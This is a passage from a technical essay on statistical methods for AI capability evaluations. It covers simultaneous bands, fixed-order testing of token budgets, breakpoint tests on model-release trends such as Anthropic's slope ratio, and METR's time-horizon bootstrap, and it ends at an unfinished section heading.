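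The DKW band requires each trajectory to either succeed or fail, so it doesn't apply to benchmarks with partial credit. It also requires the trajectories to be independent, and five runs on each of 20 tasks aren't. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* meets this condition by drawing a question at random for every trajectory. The paper also notes that evaluators can stop a trajectory at its first correct answer, because later attempts can't change the curve. If a model solves a question on 30% of its attempts, a trajectory capped at 64 attempts then takes only 3.3 on average.

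### From the band to the crossing

*Inverse set estimation and inversion of simultaneous confidence intervals* (Ren, Telschow and Schwartzman, 2022) shows how to convert a simultaneous band into a statement about where a curve exceeds a threshold. One of its examples uses a map of projected summer warming in North America to infer which regions will warm by at least 2°C.

Write $L(b)$ and $U(b)$ for the lower and upper edges of the band. If the band contains the whole true curve, two facts follow:

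- Wherever $L(b) \ge c$, the true score is at or above the threshold, because it can't be below the lower edge.
- Wherever $U(b) < c$, the true score is below the threshold, because it can't be above the upper edge.

At the remaining budgets, the band includes the threshold and the question stays open. The first crossing $B$ can't come before the first budget whose upper edge reaches $c$, or after the first budget whose lower edge does:

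$$\min\{b: U(b) \ge c\} \;\le\; B \;\le\; \min\{b: L(b) \ge c\}$$

If the lower edge never reaches $c$, the right-hand side is infinite, and the curve may never cross. With a 95% band, the whole statement is correct in at least 95% of studies.

The invented study from earlier had 100 tasks at each of five budgets and a threshold of 50%. If the evaluators drew fresh tasks for every budget, the errors are independent and the sup-t multiplier is about 2.57.

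| Budget (tokens) | Observed score | Pointwise 95% interval | Simultaneous 95% band | Reading from the simultaneous band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30% | 21.0–39.0% | 18.2–41.8% | Below 50% |
| 2 million | 38% | 28.5–47.5% | 25.5–50.5% | Open |
| 4 million | 52% | 42.2–61.8% | 39.2–64.8% | Open |
| 8 million | 61% | 51.4–70.6% | 48.5–73.5% | Open |
| 16 million | 66% | 56.7–75.3% | 53.8–78.2% | At or above 50% |

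Among the budgets tested, the first crossing is therefore from 2 million to 16 million tokens. Reading the pointwise intervals the same way would place it at 4 million or 8 million, but without the 95% guarantee. Evaluators who had decided in advance to test whether the crossing lay after 2 million and no later than 8 million could have established this from the same data. The simultaneous band gives a wider range because it allows evaluators to choose which budgets to report after seeing the results.

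The same band can be used for several thresholds at once. Ren and colleagues prove that the probability that the readings are correct for every possible threshold equals the probability that the band contains the whole curve. In this study, the first crossing of 40% is between 1 million and 8 million tokens, and the first crossing of 60% is at 4 million tokens or later, if it happens at all. These two statements and the one about 50% hold jointly with 95% confidence.

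A simultaneous band also lets a developer choose the threshold after seeing the results. If the developer raises an alert threshold from 50% to 60%, it can read the new crossing off the same band without raising the statistical error rate. Ren and colleagues designed the method with this in mind, because they think it is almost unavoidable that researchers will try several thresholds and pick the ones that give the most meaningful results.

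For a single threshold chosen in advance, the method is conservative, because the band can miss the true curve at a budget where the score is 20% without affecting the reading for a threshold of 50%. In Ren and colleagues' simulations of smooth curves, the readings for 5,000 thresholds were all correct in about 95% of studies, even with samples as small as ten curves. With five thresholds, they were all correct in about 98%. The excess coverage was larger when the errors were less correlated.

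In a study of how people's pupils respond to light after cannabis use, Yu and colleagues asked when the difference between users and non-users reaches 2 on the study's scale. The lower edge of the band reaches 2 about 1.5 seconds after the light, and they conclude that the difference reliably exceeds the threshold from then on. This is the latest time the first crossing could have happened.

The other example relates blood pressure in pregnancy to creatinine, a marker of kidney function. The estimated line reaches 130 mmHg at a creatinine level of around 80, but the lower edge of the band stays below 130 throughout the range, so average blood pressure may do so too. Yu and colleagues nevertheless conclude, from the estimated line alone, that a patient with a level of around 80 would be likely to have a blood pressure above 130.

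### Do reinforcement-trained models fall behind their base models?

Yang used a sup-t band to re-examine a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for answers a program can check. The trained models appear to score below their base models when both get many attempts. Some researchers take this as evidence that the training only makes a model more likely to find solutions its base model could already produce. Others attribute it to the choice of metric or to insufficient training. Both sides had treated the visible crossing of the trained and base models' curves as a fact.

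The curves show pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts solves a problem. Suppose that each model makes $n$ attempts at problem $i$, and that the base model succeeds $c_i$ times and the trained model $d_i$ times. The problem's contribution to the difference between the curves is

$$\psi_i(k) = \frac{\binom{n-c_i}{k} - \binom{n-d_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Each binomial coefficient in the numerator counts the ways of choosing $k$ attempts that all failed, so the formula gives the base model's chance of failing all $k$ attempts minus the trained model's. A single success can matter a great deal when $k$ is large. If the base model solves a problem once in 128 attempts and the trained model never does, the two differ on that problem by less than one percentage point at $k = 1$ but by 100 points at $k = 128$.

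Yang averages these contributions over the problems and builds a sup-t band around the average. To certify a crossover, Yang requires the lower edge to be above zero at some number of attempts and the upper edge to be below zero at a larger number. The first loss then lies between the first point where the lower edge is no longer above zero and the first point where the upper edge is below zero. This is the same inversion as for a capability threshold, except that the curve falls through zero instead of rising through $c$.

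Yang first tested nine publicly available trained models against their base models on 1,000 mathematics problems. Six of the nine observed curves fell below zero, at between 25 and 74 attempts. Only one model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B from the SimpleRL-Zoo project, met the band criterion. The upper edge of its band fell below zero only from 114 attempts onward, and by less than 0.1 percentage points.

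Even that result was not significant after adjustment for the number of models. A sup-t band controls the error rate over all the budgets for one comparison, but nine bands give nine chances of a mistake. Yang used Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value in a group of $m$ tests with 5%/$m$. The Qwen model was in a group of four, so its p-value of 0.017 was above the threshold of 0.0125.

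The negative results are weak evidence that the other models never fall behind. For one of them, ProRL-1.5B, Yang estimated that the study had only a 14% chance of certifying a crossover as small as the one in the data. The chance of detecting any loss was 21%, and raising it to 80% would have taken 8,000 problems instead of 1,000. Adding attempts per problem helps less than adding problems, because it doesn't reduce the differences between problems. For another model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, Yang compared two ways of allocating about a million generated answers, split equally between the trained model and its base model. The chance of detecting the loss was 88% if each model made 128 attempts at each of 4,000 problems, and 49% if each made 512 attempts at each of 1,000 problems.

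Yang then assembled 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data, allowed longer answers (a length limit can itself create or hide a crossover), and chose the analysis method before collecting any results. Each model made 128 attempts per problem. The leads below are in percentage points.

| Trained model | Lead at 1 attempt | Lead at 128 attempts | First loss |
|---|---|---|---|
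| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | 11 to 61 attempts |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | 12 to 63 attempts |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | 34 attempts or later, or never |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | 6 attempts or later, or never |

The first two crossovers remain significant after Holm's correction. The band for DeepScaleR shows where its interval comes from:

| Attempts | Lead (points) | Lower edge | Upper edge |
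|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +7.60 | +6.55 | +8.64 |
| 10 | +1.04 | +0.10 | +1.98 |
| 12 | +0.77 | −0.18 | +1.72 |
| 24 | −0.11 | −1.15 | +0.93 |
| 48 | −0.94 | −2.11 | +0.23 |
| 61 | −1.23 | −2.46 | −0.01 |
| 128 | −1.98 | −3.59 | −0.37 |

The observed curve first falls below zero at 22 attempts, but the data are compatible with a first loss anywhere from 11 to 61. A pointwise band would have given a narrower range, since it excludes zero at both 12 and 48 attempts. The ends of the interval are slightly uncertain. The band's upper edge is only just below zero at 61 attempts, and computing the band over ten points instead of 128 changes the interval to 9 to 64. The existence of the crossover is more certain, because Yang found it in all 20 repetitions of the bootstrap with different random numbers.

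None of these bands covers more than 128 attempts, so the two larger models could still fall behind with more attempts. Yang also trained several small models and tested them with up to 4,096 attempts on 3,000 new problems. All four trained with reinforcement learning fell behind their base model at around 200 attempts, whereas one trained on worked solutions stayed ahead throughout.

### What a guaranteed band costs

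The sup-t band's coverage is only approximate in finite samples. Sarkar and Baichoo, in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, calculate how many answers evaluators need for a band with guaranteed coverage. They study best-of-k curves, where a model produces $k$ answers and a scoring rule picks one. The DKW band doesn't apply to these curves because they can fall as $k$ grows, when a wrong answer with a high score displaces a correct one.

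Their main example uses 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of expert knowledge, and every value of $k$ from 1 to 64. They want a 95% simultaneous band that extends at most 1/32, or about three percentage points, on either side of the estimate.

| Purpose | Method | Answers generated |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the curve | 64 answers to each question | 6,400 |
| Certify the curve | Fixed design with exact binomial intervals | 192,000 |
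| Certify the curve | Paired audit (average of three runs) | 79,133 |

The fixed design repeats the drawing exercise 30 times. It needs that many repeats because it has to work for any pattern of results, including one where the model has a 50% chance of success on every question. Real models are more consistent. In the benchmarks that Sarkar and Baichoo examined, about three-quarters of the variance at 64 answers came from some questions being harder than others. If the claim concerns only the listed questions, evaluators can remove that part of the variance by asking every question equally often.

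They also need an interval that becomes narrower when the remaining variance is small. The paired audit gets one by running rounds in pairs. In each round, the model answers every question afresh up to $k$ times, and the scoring rule picks an answer. If the pick is correct with probability $p$, the two rounds' scores on that question differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the variance. The evaluators can therefore measure the variance by counting how often the scores differ, without estimating $p$ for each question.

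In a simplified form, with $N$ picks in total and $D$ disagreements at a given $k$, the band extends either side of the observed accuracy by

$$\frac{\psi(\lambda)\,D + \ln(2K/\alpha)}{\lambda N}, \qquad \psi(\lambda) = -\ln(1-\lambda) - \lambda.$$

$K$ is the number of budgets, 64 here, and $\alpha$ is the error rate, which the audit sets just below 5% to leave room for a final check. The audit updates the tuning parameter $\lambda$, which lies between 0 and 1, before each pair based on the disagreements so far. If the rounds disagree on 10% of questions, the formula gives a half-width below 1/32 after 12 rounds. If they disagree on half the questions, this takes about 44 rounds, more than in the fixed design. If the band is still too wide at a predetermined round, the final check therefore uses exact binomial intervals to end the audit.

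The audit also needs fewer answers because it drops each budget once its interval is narrow enough. After the largest budgets are dropped, the model no longer has to produce 64 answers per question. In the MMLU-Pro study, generating the answers cost $1.91 for the paired audit and $4.61 for the fixed design.

Sarkar and Baichoo compared the audit with other guaranteed methods on 185 sets of stored answers and scores, for which they could calculate the true curve. The audit needed a median of 0.74 times as many answers as the alternative that needed the fewest for 64 budgets, and 0.53 times as many for 1,024. For a coarser band of 1/16 either side, the audit needed more answers than the best alternative on every set, with a median of 1.40 times as many, because its first two rounds alone used more answers than a complete fixed design.

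On the same stored answers, a nominal 95% bootstrap band missed the true curve in 58 of 925 runs (6.3%), slightly more than the roughly 46 misses expected at that level. The paired audit's bands missed the true curve in none of 3,255 runs on these and 32 further sets, which suggests that they are wider than necessary in typical cases. A guarantee makes most sense where slightly exceeding the stated error rate would matter, or where evaluators have too few tasks to trust the bootstrap.

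An evaluator checking whether a model reaches a threshold $c$ may not need all 79,133 answers. The paired audit's band is valid after every pair of rounds, so the evaluator can stop as soon as its lower edge reaches $c$ at any one budget, even if the band is still wide elsewhere. That supports the claim that the model reaches the threshold somewhere in the range. Locating the first crossing more precisely takes more answers, mostly at the budgets where the band still includes $c$.

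## Testing budgets in a fixed order, and curves that can only rise

Simultaneous bands and the Bonferroni correction account for several tests by widening every interval. Evaluators can avoid the extra width if they fix the order of the tests before seeing any results and agree to stop at the first test that fails.

### From the largest budget down

To find out where a model reaches a threshold $c$, the evaluators proceed as follows:

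1. Choose $c$, the error rate $\alpha$ and the budgets in advance, and list the budgets from largest to smallest.
2. At the largest budget, test the null hypothesis that the true score is below $c$, using the full error rate $\alpha$.
3. If the test rejects, declare that the model reaches $c$ at that budget. Move to the next budget down and test it, again at $\alpha$.
4. Stop at the first test that doesn't reject. Declare nothing about that budget or any smaller one, however high their scores.

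Statisticians call this fixed-sequence testing. In the invented study with 100 fresh tasks at each of five budgets and a threshold of 50%, the one-sided 95% lower bound is 58.2% at 16 million tokens and 53.0% at 8 million, so both tests reject. At 4 million it is 43.8%, so the evaluators stop. They can declare that the model reaches 50% at both 8 million and 16 million, with a family-wise error rate of 5%. The Bonferroni correction supported only the claim at 16 million.

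To see why no adjustment is necessary, suppose the true score is below $c$ at one or more of the budgets, and let $b^*$ be the largest of these. At every budget above $b^*$ the model really does reach $c$, so any declaration there is correct. The evaluators can make a false declaration only if they get as far as $b^*$ and the test there rejects. Therefore

$$P(\text{any false declaration}) \le P(\text{the test at } b^* \text{ rejects}) \le \alpha.$$

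The proof requires a testing order that the results can't influence, but not independent tests or a rising curve. If the evaluators started at whichever budget had the highest observed score, which true null hypothesis they tested first would depend partly on chance errors, and the last inequality could fail.

Any order fixed in advance is valid, but a poor one has little statistical power. If the evaluators had started at 1 million tokens and worked up, they would have stopped at the first test, because the observed score there is only 30%.

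Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, use fixed-sequence testing to choose settings for machine-learning models with a guaranteed limit on errors. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, apply this framework to token budgets for services that cut a model's reasoning short to save money. They look for budgets at which the service loses at most 5% of all questions, counting a question as lost if the model would have answered it correctly with full reasoning. For one model on arithmetic problems, a certified budget saved 33.6% of the generated tokens.

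### The smallest effective dose

Drug researchers face a similar problem when they look for the minimum effective dose, the lowest dose that beats a control by a clinically meaningful margin. In *Stepwise Confidence Intervals without Multiplicity Adjustment for Dose Response and Toxicity Studies*, Hsu and Berger (1998) test the highest dose first and work down.

One of their examples has nine doses and a zero-dose control, with six subjects in each group. The margin is 7 units on the study's response scale. An ordinary one-sided 95% lower limit is 7.5 units below the observed difference from the control. Dunnett's method, which adjusts for comparing several doses with one control, puts the limit 11.1 units below that difference.

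| Dose (mg/kg) | Difference from control | Ordinary lower limit | Dunnett's lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 50.7 | 43.2 | 39.6 |
| 4.0 | 48.0 | 40.5 | 36.9 |
| 3.5 | 47.9 | 40.4 | 36.8 |
| 3.0 | 48.9 | 41.4 | 37.8 |
| 2.5 | 32.4 | 24.9 | 21.3 |
| 2.0 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 3.9 |
| 1.5 | 7.9 | 0.4 | −3.2 |

The ordinary limits are above 7 at every dose tested down to 2.0 mg/kg but not at 1.5 mg/kg, so the fixed-order estimate of the minimum effective dose is 2.0 mg/kg. Dunnett's method gives 2.5 mg/kg from the same data.

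Hsu and Berger point out that researchers can also run the trial in this order, giving a lower dose only after a higher one has worked, which exposes fewer patients to ineffective doses. Evaluators who run a model separately at each budget could save computation in the same way. The saving is limited because the largest budget, which uses the most computation, comes first.

For toxicity, Hsu and Berger reverse the order, starting at the lowest dose and moving up as long as they can show each dose is safe. Evaluators can likewise start at the smallest budget, test the null hypothesis that the model has reached $c$, and move up until a test fails to reject. This gives a lower limit on the first crossing, while testing from the top gives an upper limit. If each sequence of tests has an error rate of 2.5%, the two limits hold together with at least 95% confidence.

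This needs only the ordinary two-sided 95% intervals from the invented study. Testing down from the largest budget, the lower ends are 56.7% at 16 million tokens, 51.4% at 8 million and 42.2% at 4 million, so the model reaches 50% at 16 million and 8 million, and testing stops at 4 million. Testing up from the smallest budget, the upper ends are 39.0% at 1 million, 47.5% at 2 million and 61.8% at 4 million, so the model is below 50% at 1 million and 2 million. Among the tested budgets, the first crossing is therefore at 4 million or 8 million tokens.

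This range is narrower than the simultaneous band's range of 2 million to 16 million because the evaluators gave up the freedom to change the threshold or the order after seeing the data. Scanning the budgets upwards for the first lower end above 50% would give the same answer here but have a higher error rate.

### When a dip ends the search

Stopping at the first failure means that one failed test at a large budget prevents any smaller budget from being declared significant. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2022 guidance on trials with several endpoints gives an example. If the first test has a p-value of 0.59 and the second 0.001, the second result doesn't count as statistically significant, although it would have with a Bonferroni correction.

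The same can happen with doses. Researchers tested the drug AZD1981 at 400, 100, 40 and 10 mg, in that order. *Model selection and averaging of nonlinear mixed-effect models* explains that if 100 mg passed and 40 mg failed, they would take 100 mg as the minimum effective dose, even though 10 mg might also have passed.

AI models sometimes do worse with the largest budget. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025), a report on a model that handles images as well as text, compares caps of 2,000 to 12,000 reasoning tokens with unrestricted reasoning of up to 16,384 tokens. On several tasks a cap improved accuracy, possibly because it cut off reasoning that had fallen into repetitive loops. If a model's true score is below the threshold at the largest budget, the fixed-order procedure will declare nothing at least 95% of the time, even if the true score is far above the threshold at half that budget.

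Hsu and Berger advise against their procedure when researchers expect the response to rise and then fall, although it still controls the error rate, which some alternatives fail to do. In one case Hsu and Berger describe, a middle dose has an enormous effect and the highest dose has none. Fitting a curve that can't fall averages the two doses, so researchers almost always declare the highest dose effective. Evaluators who fitted such a curve through a real dip could make the same mistake at the token cap.

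A safer remedy is to start from several points in the order and divide $\alpha$ among them, as Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and a model scores 65% at 8 million tokens and 48% at 16 million, with 100 fresh tasks at each budget. Evaluators who started only at 16 million would declare nothing. If they had planned to start at both budgets, with an error rate of 2.5% for each, the lower bound at 8 million would be about 56%, and they could declare the threshold reached there. In the original study, splitting $\alpha$ would not have changed the result, since the lower bounds at both budgets still exceed 50%.

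The fallback procedure reserves part of $\alpha$ for every test, so testing can continue after one fails to reject. When a test rejects, its share passes to the next one. *Graphical approaches for the control of generalised error rates* (2020) describes this procedure as a modified fixed sequence. The method in *False Discovery Rate Control in Ordered Sequential Testing* (2026) can also continue after a failure, but it controls only the false discovery rate, which is too weak a guarantee for locating a first crossing.

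### Curves that rise by construction

Cumulative elicitation curves can't fall, so a single test at the cap is enough to check whether the model reaches $c$ anywhere in the range. To find where it first does so, evaluators can scan a pointwise band from the smallest budget up. This inflates the error rate on other kinds of curve, but it doesn't here as long as the lower limit rises with the number of successes.

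Suppose the evaluators run $n$ independent trajectories, each on a randomly drawn task, and each either succeeds or fails. Let $X(b)$ be the number that have succeeded within $b$ tokens. It has a binomial distribution with success probability $\theta(b)$, the true score at that budget. For $x$ successes, the exact lower limit $L(x)$ is the success rate at which $x$ or more successes would occur with probability $\alpha$:

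$$P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n, L(x)) \ge x\big) = \alpha, \qquad L(0) = 0.$$

More successes give a higher limit. Since $X(b)$ never falls as the budget grows, neither does $L(X(b))$.

Now suppose the evaluators declare a crossing at a budget $b$ where the true score is still below $c$. Let $b^*$ be the largest tested budget at which the true score is below $c$. The true curve can't fall, so $b$ is no larger than $b^*$. The lower limit at $b^*$ is at least as high as the one at $b$, so it also clears $c$, and it is wrong too. A false crossing anywhere therefore implies a false one at $b^*$:

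$$P(\text{false crossing anywhere}) \le P\big(L(X(b^*)) \ge c\big) \le \alpha.$$

The true curve determines $b^*$ before the study begins, so the last step involves only one ordinary confidence limit. The argument doesn't depend on the number of budgets, so evaluators can scan every token count up to the cap. Scanning upwards gives the same answer as testing from the top down, because once the limit clears $c$ at one budget, it clears $c$ at every larger budget.

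Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, prove a more general result for error rates that can only fall as a setting increases. They choose the smallest setting such that a pointwise bound meets the target at that setting and at every larger one. The result holds even if the bound itself rises in places.

Suppose the five scores in the invented study had come from one set of 100 trajectories, with 30, 38, 52, 61 and 66 successes by the five budgets. At the 5% level, the exact lower limit reaches 50% once there are 59 successes, because a model with a true score of 50% has a 4.4% chance of 59 or more. The scan stops at 8 million tokens, where there are 61 successes, and its error rate is at most 4.4%. With fresh trajectories at each budget, the same rule could have an error rate of about 20%.

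### A confidence interval for tokens to success

The evaluators can do this without choosing separate budgets. They can sort the trajectories by the number of tokens each used before its first success, with those that never succeeded at the end. The 59th value is then an upper limit on the first crossing of 50%.

The first crossing of 50% is the median number of tokens to success, and in general the first crossing of $c$ is the $c$-quantile. The scan therefore amounts to a standard confidence limit for a quantile. The upper limit is the $r$-th smallest value, where $r$ is the smallest whole number with

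$$P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n, c) \ge r\big) \le \alpha.$$

The lower limit is the $s$-th smallest value, where $s$ is the largest whole number with

$$P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n, c) \le s-1\big) \le \alpha.$$

With 100 trajectories, a threshold of 50% and an error rate of 2.5% at each end, the interval runs from the 40th success to the 61st. If the 40th success came at 2.2 million tokens and the 61st at 7.9 million, the evaluators could report with 95% confidence that the true curve first reaches 50% between those two points. If only 55 trajectories had succeeded, the upper limit would be infinite, because the curve might never reach the threshold.

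The DKW band would run from the 37th value to the 64th, since it covers all thresholds at once. The difference is larger at low thresholds. To show that a curve has reached 5%, evaluators need 11 successes in 100 trajectories with the quantile method and 19 with the DKW band.

The quantile interval is valid only for a threshold chosen in advance. Evaluators who choose the threshold after seeing the curve need a simultaneous band. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) develops one-sided bands for losses that only rise or only fall.

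### Where scanning stops being harmless

If evaluators run the model afresh at every budget, a lucky batch at 2 million tokens doesn't affect the results at 4 million. The observed curve can then fall even if the true one rises, and a false crossing at one budget no longer implies a false one at $b^*$. Testing from the largest budget down is still valid. Replacing each score with the highest so far would stop the plotted curve from falling, but it wouldn't help, because it would carry lucky scores forward to larger budgets.

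Even the true score can fall as $k$ increases on a best-of-$k$ curve if the verifier is imperfect. It can also fall when evaluators divide a fixed number of tokens among more parallel trajectories. McFadyen and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse on FrontierMath with a total of 10 million tokens split among ten trajectories than with the same total in one.

Scoring a model's latest answer also doesn't guarantee a rising curve, because the model may abandon a correct answer. Dong and colleagues interrupted a model's reasoning on a question about two people's ages after 0, 128, 256, 384 and 512 tokens, and its answers were 99, 99, 112, 119 and 109. The last was correct, and the model kept it until it finished. In the main experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, models often moved away from good answers on HealthBench but kept their correct ones on SWE-Bench Pro.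 A latest-answer curve may therefore still rise on a particular benchmark.

Even on a cumulative curve, the lower limit can fall if the standard error grows faster than the score. For example, on a benchmark with partial credit, each of 100 tasks might have earned exactly 11% by 1 million tokens. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the usual lower limit is also 11%. If one task rises to 100% at a larger budget, the average rises to 11.9%, but the one-sided 95% lower limit drops to 10.4%. The limit would then be below a threshold of 10.5% that it had exceeded at 1 million tokens.

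Evaluators can prevent this by using a margin that is the same at every budget. For independent scores between 0 and 1, Bates and colleagues derive one from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average. For a capability curve, the lower limit becomes

$$\hat\theta(b) - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

With 100 tasks and a 5% error rate, the margin is 12.2 percentage points, compared with about 8.2 for the usual limit at a score of 50%. The limit with the wider margin rises whenever the score does, so scanning is harmless again, even with partial credit. Bates and colleagues recommend tighter bounds in practice, but with those, the evaluators should require every larger budget to clear the threshold too.

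Repeated runs on the same task cause a different problem, because the binomial limit assumes independent trajectories. Suppose evaluators run five trajectories on each of 20 tasks, and the model either always or never solves a given task. It needs to solve only 12 of the 20 tasks to exceed the cut-off of 59 successes in 100 trajectories. A model with a true score of 50% would do so about 25% of the time. This error is already present at each single budget, and scanning doesn't add to it. The evaluators can average the five trajectories for each task and apply the constant margin with $n = 20$, which widens the margin to about 27 percentage points.

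## Thresholds on trends across model releases

Evaluators also plot one point per model against its release date and look for when the trend speeds up or passes a set level. More test runs make each point more precise, but only new models add points, so these trends often rest on ten points or fewer. The points also come from different systems, so they aren't repeated draws of one curve. Evaluators then recheck the trend with every release.

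### Anthropic's slope ratio

One threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is crossed when AI compresses two years of progress into one. To watch for this, Anthropic introduced a slope ratio in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The ratio comes from the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that puts model ability and benchmark difficulty on the same scale. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

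The calculation has three steps:

1. Plot Anthropic's own models against release date, keeping only those that set a new record.
2. Choose an earlier model as the breakpoint, and fit one straight line before it and another after it.
3. Divide the later slope by the earlier one.

Anthropic did this with a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (a ratio of 1.86) with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (a ratio of 4.28) with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6.

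The higher ratio depends on a single new score, because Mythos Preview is the only model after Opus 4.6, and on how soon that model appeared. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year and a new model comes out two months after the last one. If the model is exactly on trend, it should gain 2.5 points. If its measured score is 2 points too high by chance, it appears to gain 4.5, which is 27 points a year and a ratio of 1.8. With the same error after six months, the ratio would be about 1.3.

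Mythos Preview's score is uncertain because most of the benchmarks are too easy for it. Anthropic calculated the score's error bars from 100 refits, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks. For a simple average, leaving out a random 20% produces only half the variation that a new set of benchmarks would, so the error bars may be too narrow.

Keeping only record-setting models also affects the slope. Anthropic later reported that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line through its predecessors, while Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days afterwards, was 1.0 point above it. Opus 4.7 is excluded from the calculation because it scored below Mythos Preview, but including it would have lowered the later slope.

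Anthropic accepted that its capabilities had started to rise faster, but gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace:

- Interviews with staff attributed the gains it could identify to human research, done without significant help from AI.
- The slope up to Mythos Preview could only reflect help from earlier models.
- Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that gain.
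- Early reports of major research contributions by the model shrank when Anthropic followed them up.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. The most important factor was everyday experience with the model, which didn't seem close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, particularly senior ones.

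In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thinks the most likely explanations for the jump are chance and an unusually large increase in training compute. Todd cites outside estimates that put Mythos Preview on trend on Epoch's public index, but a reader points out that these were converted from Anthropic's figures, so they are not independent evidence.

### The autumn 2026 assessments

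Anthropic kept a section on the index in its system card for Claude Opus 5. In September 2026, Anthropic described the ability of Claude Mythos 5.1 to speed up its research as "in line with current trends".

In the November system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) disputes the card's finding on autonomy.

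METR wrote those observations in September, before it completed a broader study with much more access to internal information. In that study, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

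An interval of 1.3 to 3 supports the claim that progress has accelerated, because it excludes 1. It doesn't settle whether the pace has doubled, because 2 is well inside it. Anthropic's threshold also counts only the part of the acceleration that AI causes. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

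### Searching for the breakpoint

An evaluator who tries several breakpoints and reports the largest bend is scanning, just like one who looks along a pointwise band. The null hypothesis is that one straight line fits the whole period. For each breakpoint $\tau$, let $t(\tau)$ be the estimated change in slope divided by its standard error. The standard remedy is to test the largest of these values:

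$$\max_\tau |t(\tau)|$$

Taking the maximum over possible breakpoints is the same idea as a sup-t band, which takes it over budgets. In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews derived the large-sample distribution of this maximum. When a single parameter may have changed at any point in the middle 70% of the data, the 5% cut-off rises from 1.96 standard errors to about 3.

That cut-off doesn't suit Anthropic's series. Andrews derived it for long series without a time trend, but Anthropic's has nine models and a rising trend. The usual search also skips breakpoints in the first and last 15% of the data, which would exclude the one at Opus 4.6 because only one of the nine models comes after it.

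With so few points, evaluators can simulate the cut-off. They generate many sets of nine scores scattered at random around a straight line, using the real release dates, and compute the maximum for each set. The slope and amount of scatter they choose make no difference. If the real scatter is independent, normal and equally large at every date, the test has exactly the stated error rate, for the same reason that a global envelope test does.

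Searching over breakpoints does not by itself raise the false-positive rate much here, because neighbouring breakpoints share most of their data. For nine evenly spaced releases with a known amount of scatter, testing each of the last three possible breakpoints at a one-sided 5% level gives a false-positive rate of about 9%. Testing all seven possible breakpoints gives a rate of at most 16%.

The shortage of data is a bigger problem. Suppose a company releases a model every three months, the trend in scores rises by 15 points a year, and scores typically scatter by 1.5 points around the trend line. If the slope doubles after the eighth model, the ninth should be 3.75 points above the old trend. The standard error of that gap is 1.9 points, so a test that allows for three breakpoints would detect the doubling only slightly more than half the time. If the slope had doubled after the sixth model,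 the test would almost always detect it, because three models would lie on the new line.

The best check on an apparent acceleration is therefore to wait for more releases. Later releases have made that check possible for a speed-up around the start of 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the measure described next, finds growth of about tenfold a year since then, compared with about threefold before. Epoch AI also dates a faster trend in its index to early 2024.

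### How METR measures time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a four-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for four hours.

As METR explains in an account of its statistical methods, its suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and each model typically attempts every task eight times. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% for short tasks to near zero for long ones:

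$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human needs for the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the left-hand side to a success rate $p$ and solving for $t$ gives the horizon at that rate:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The bracket equals 1 at 50%, so the 50% horizon is $h$, and it equals one quarter at 80%. If $h$ is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 1 hour 11 minutes when $\beta$ is 0.6 and 3 hours when $\beta$ is 1.

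METR computes the confidence interval with a hierarchical bootstrap:

1. Draw task families at random, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each task drawn, draw attempts in the same way.
4. Refit the curve and record the horizon.
5. Repeat many times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the recorded horizons.

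The more than 1,800 results are not independent, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again and may fail similar tasks for the same reason. Resampling the attempts alone would ignore this dependence.

### What "above four hours" would need

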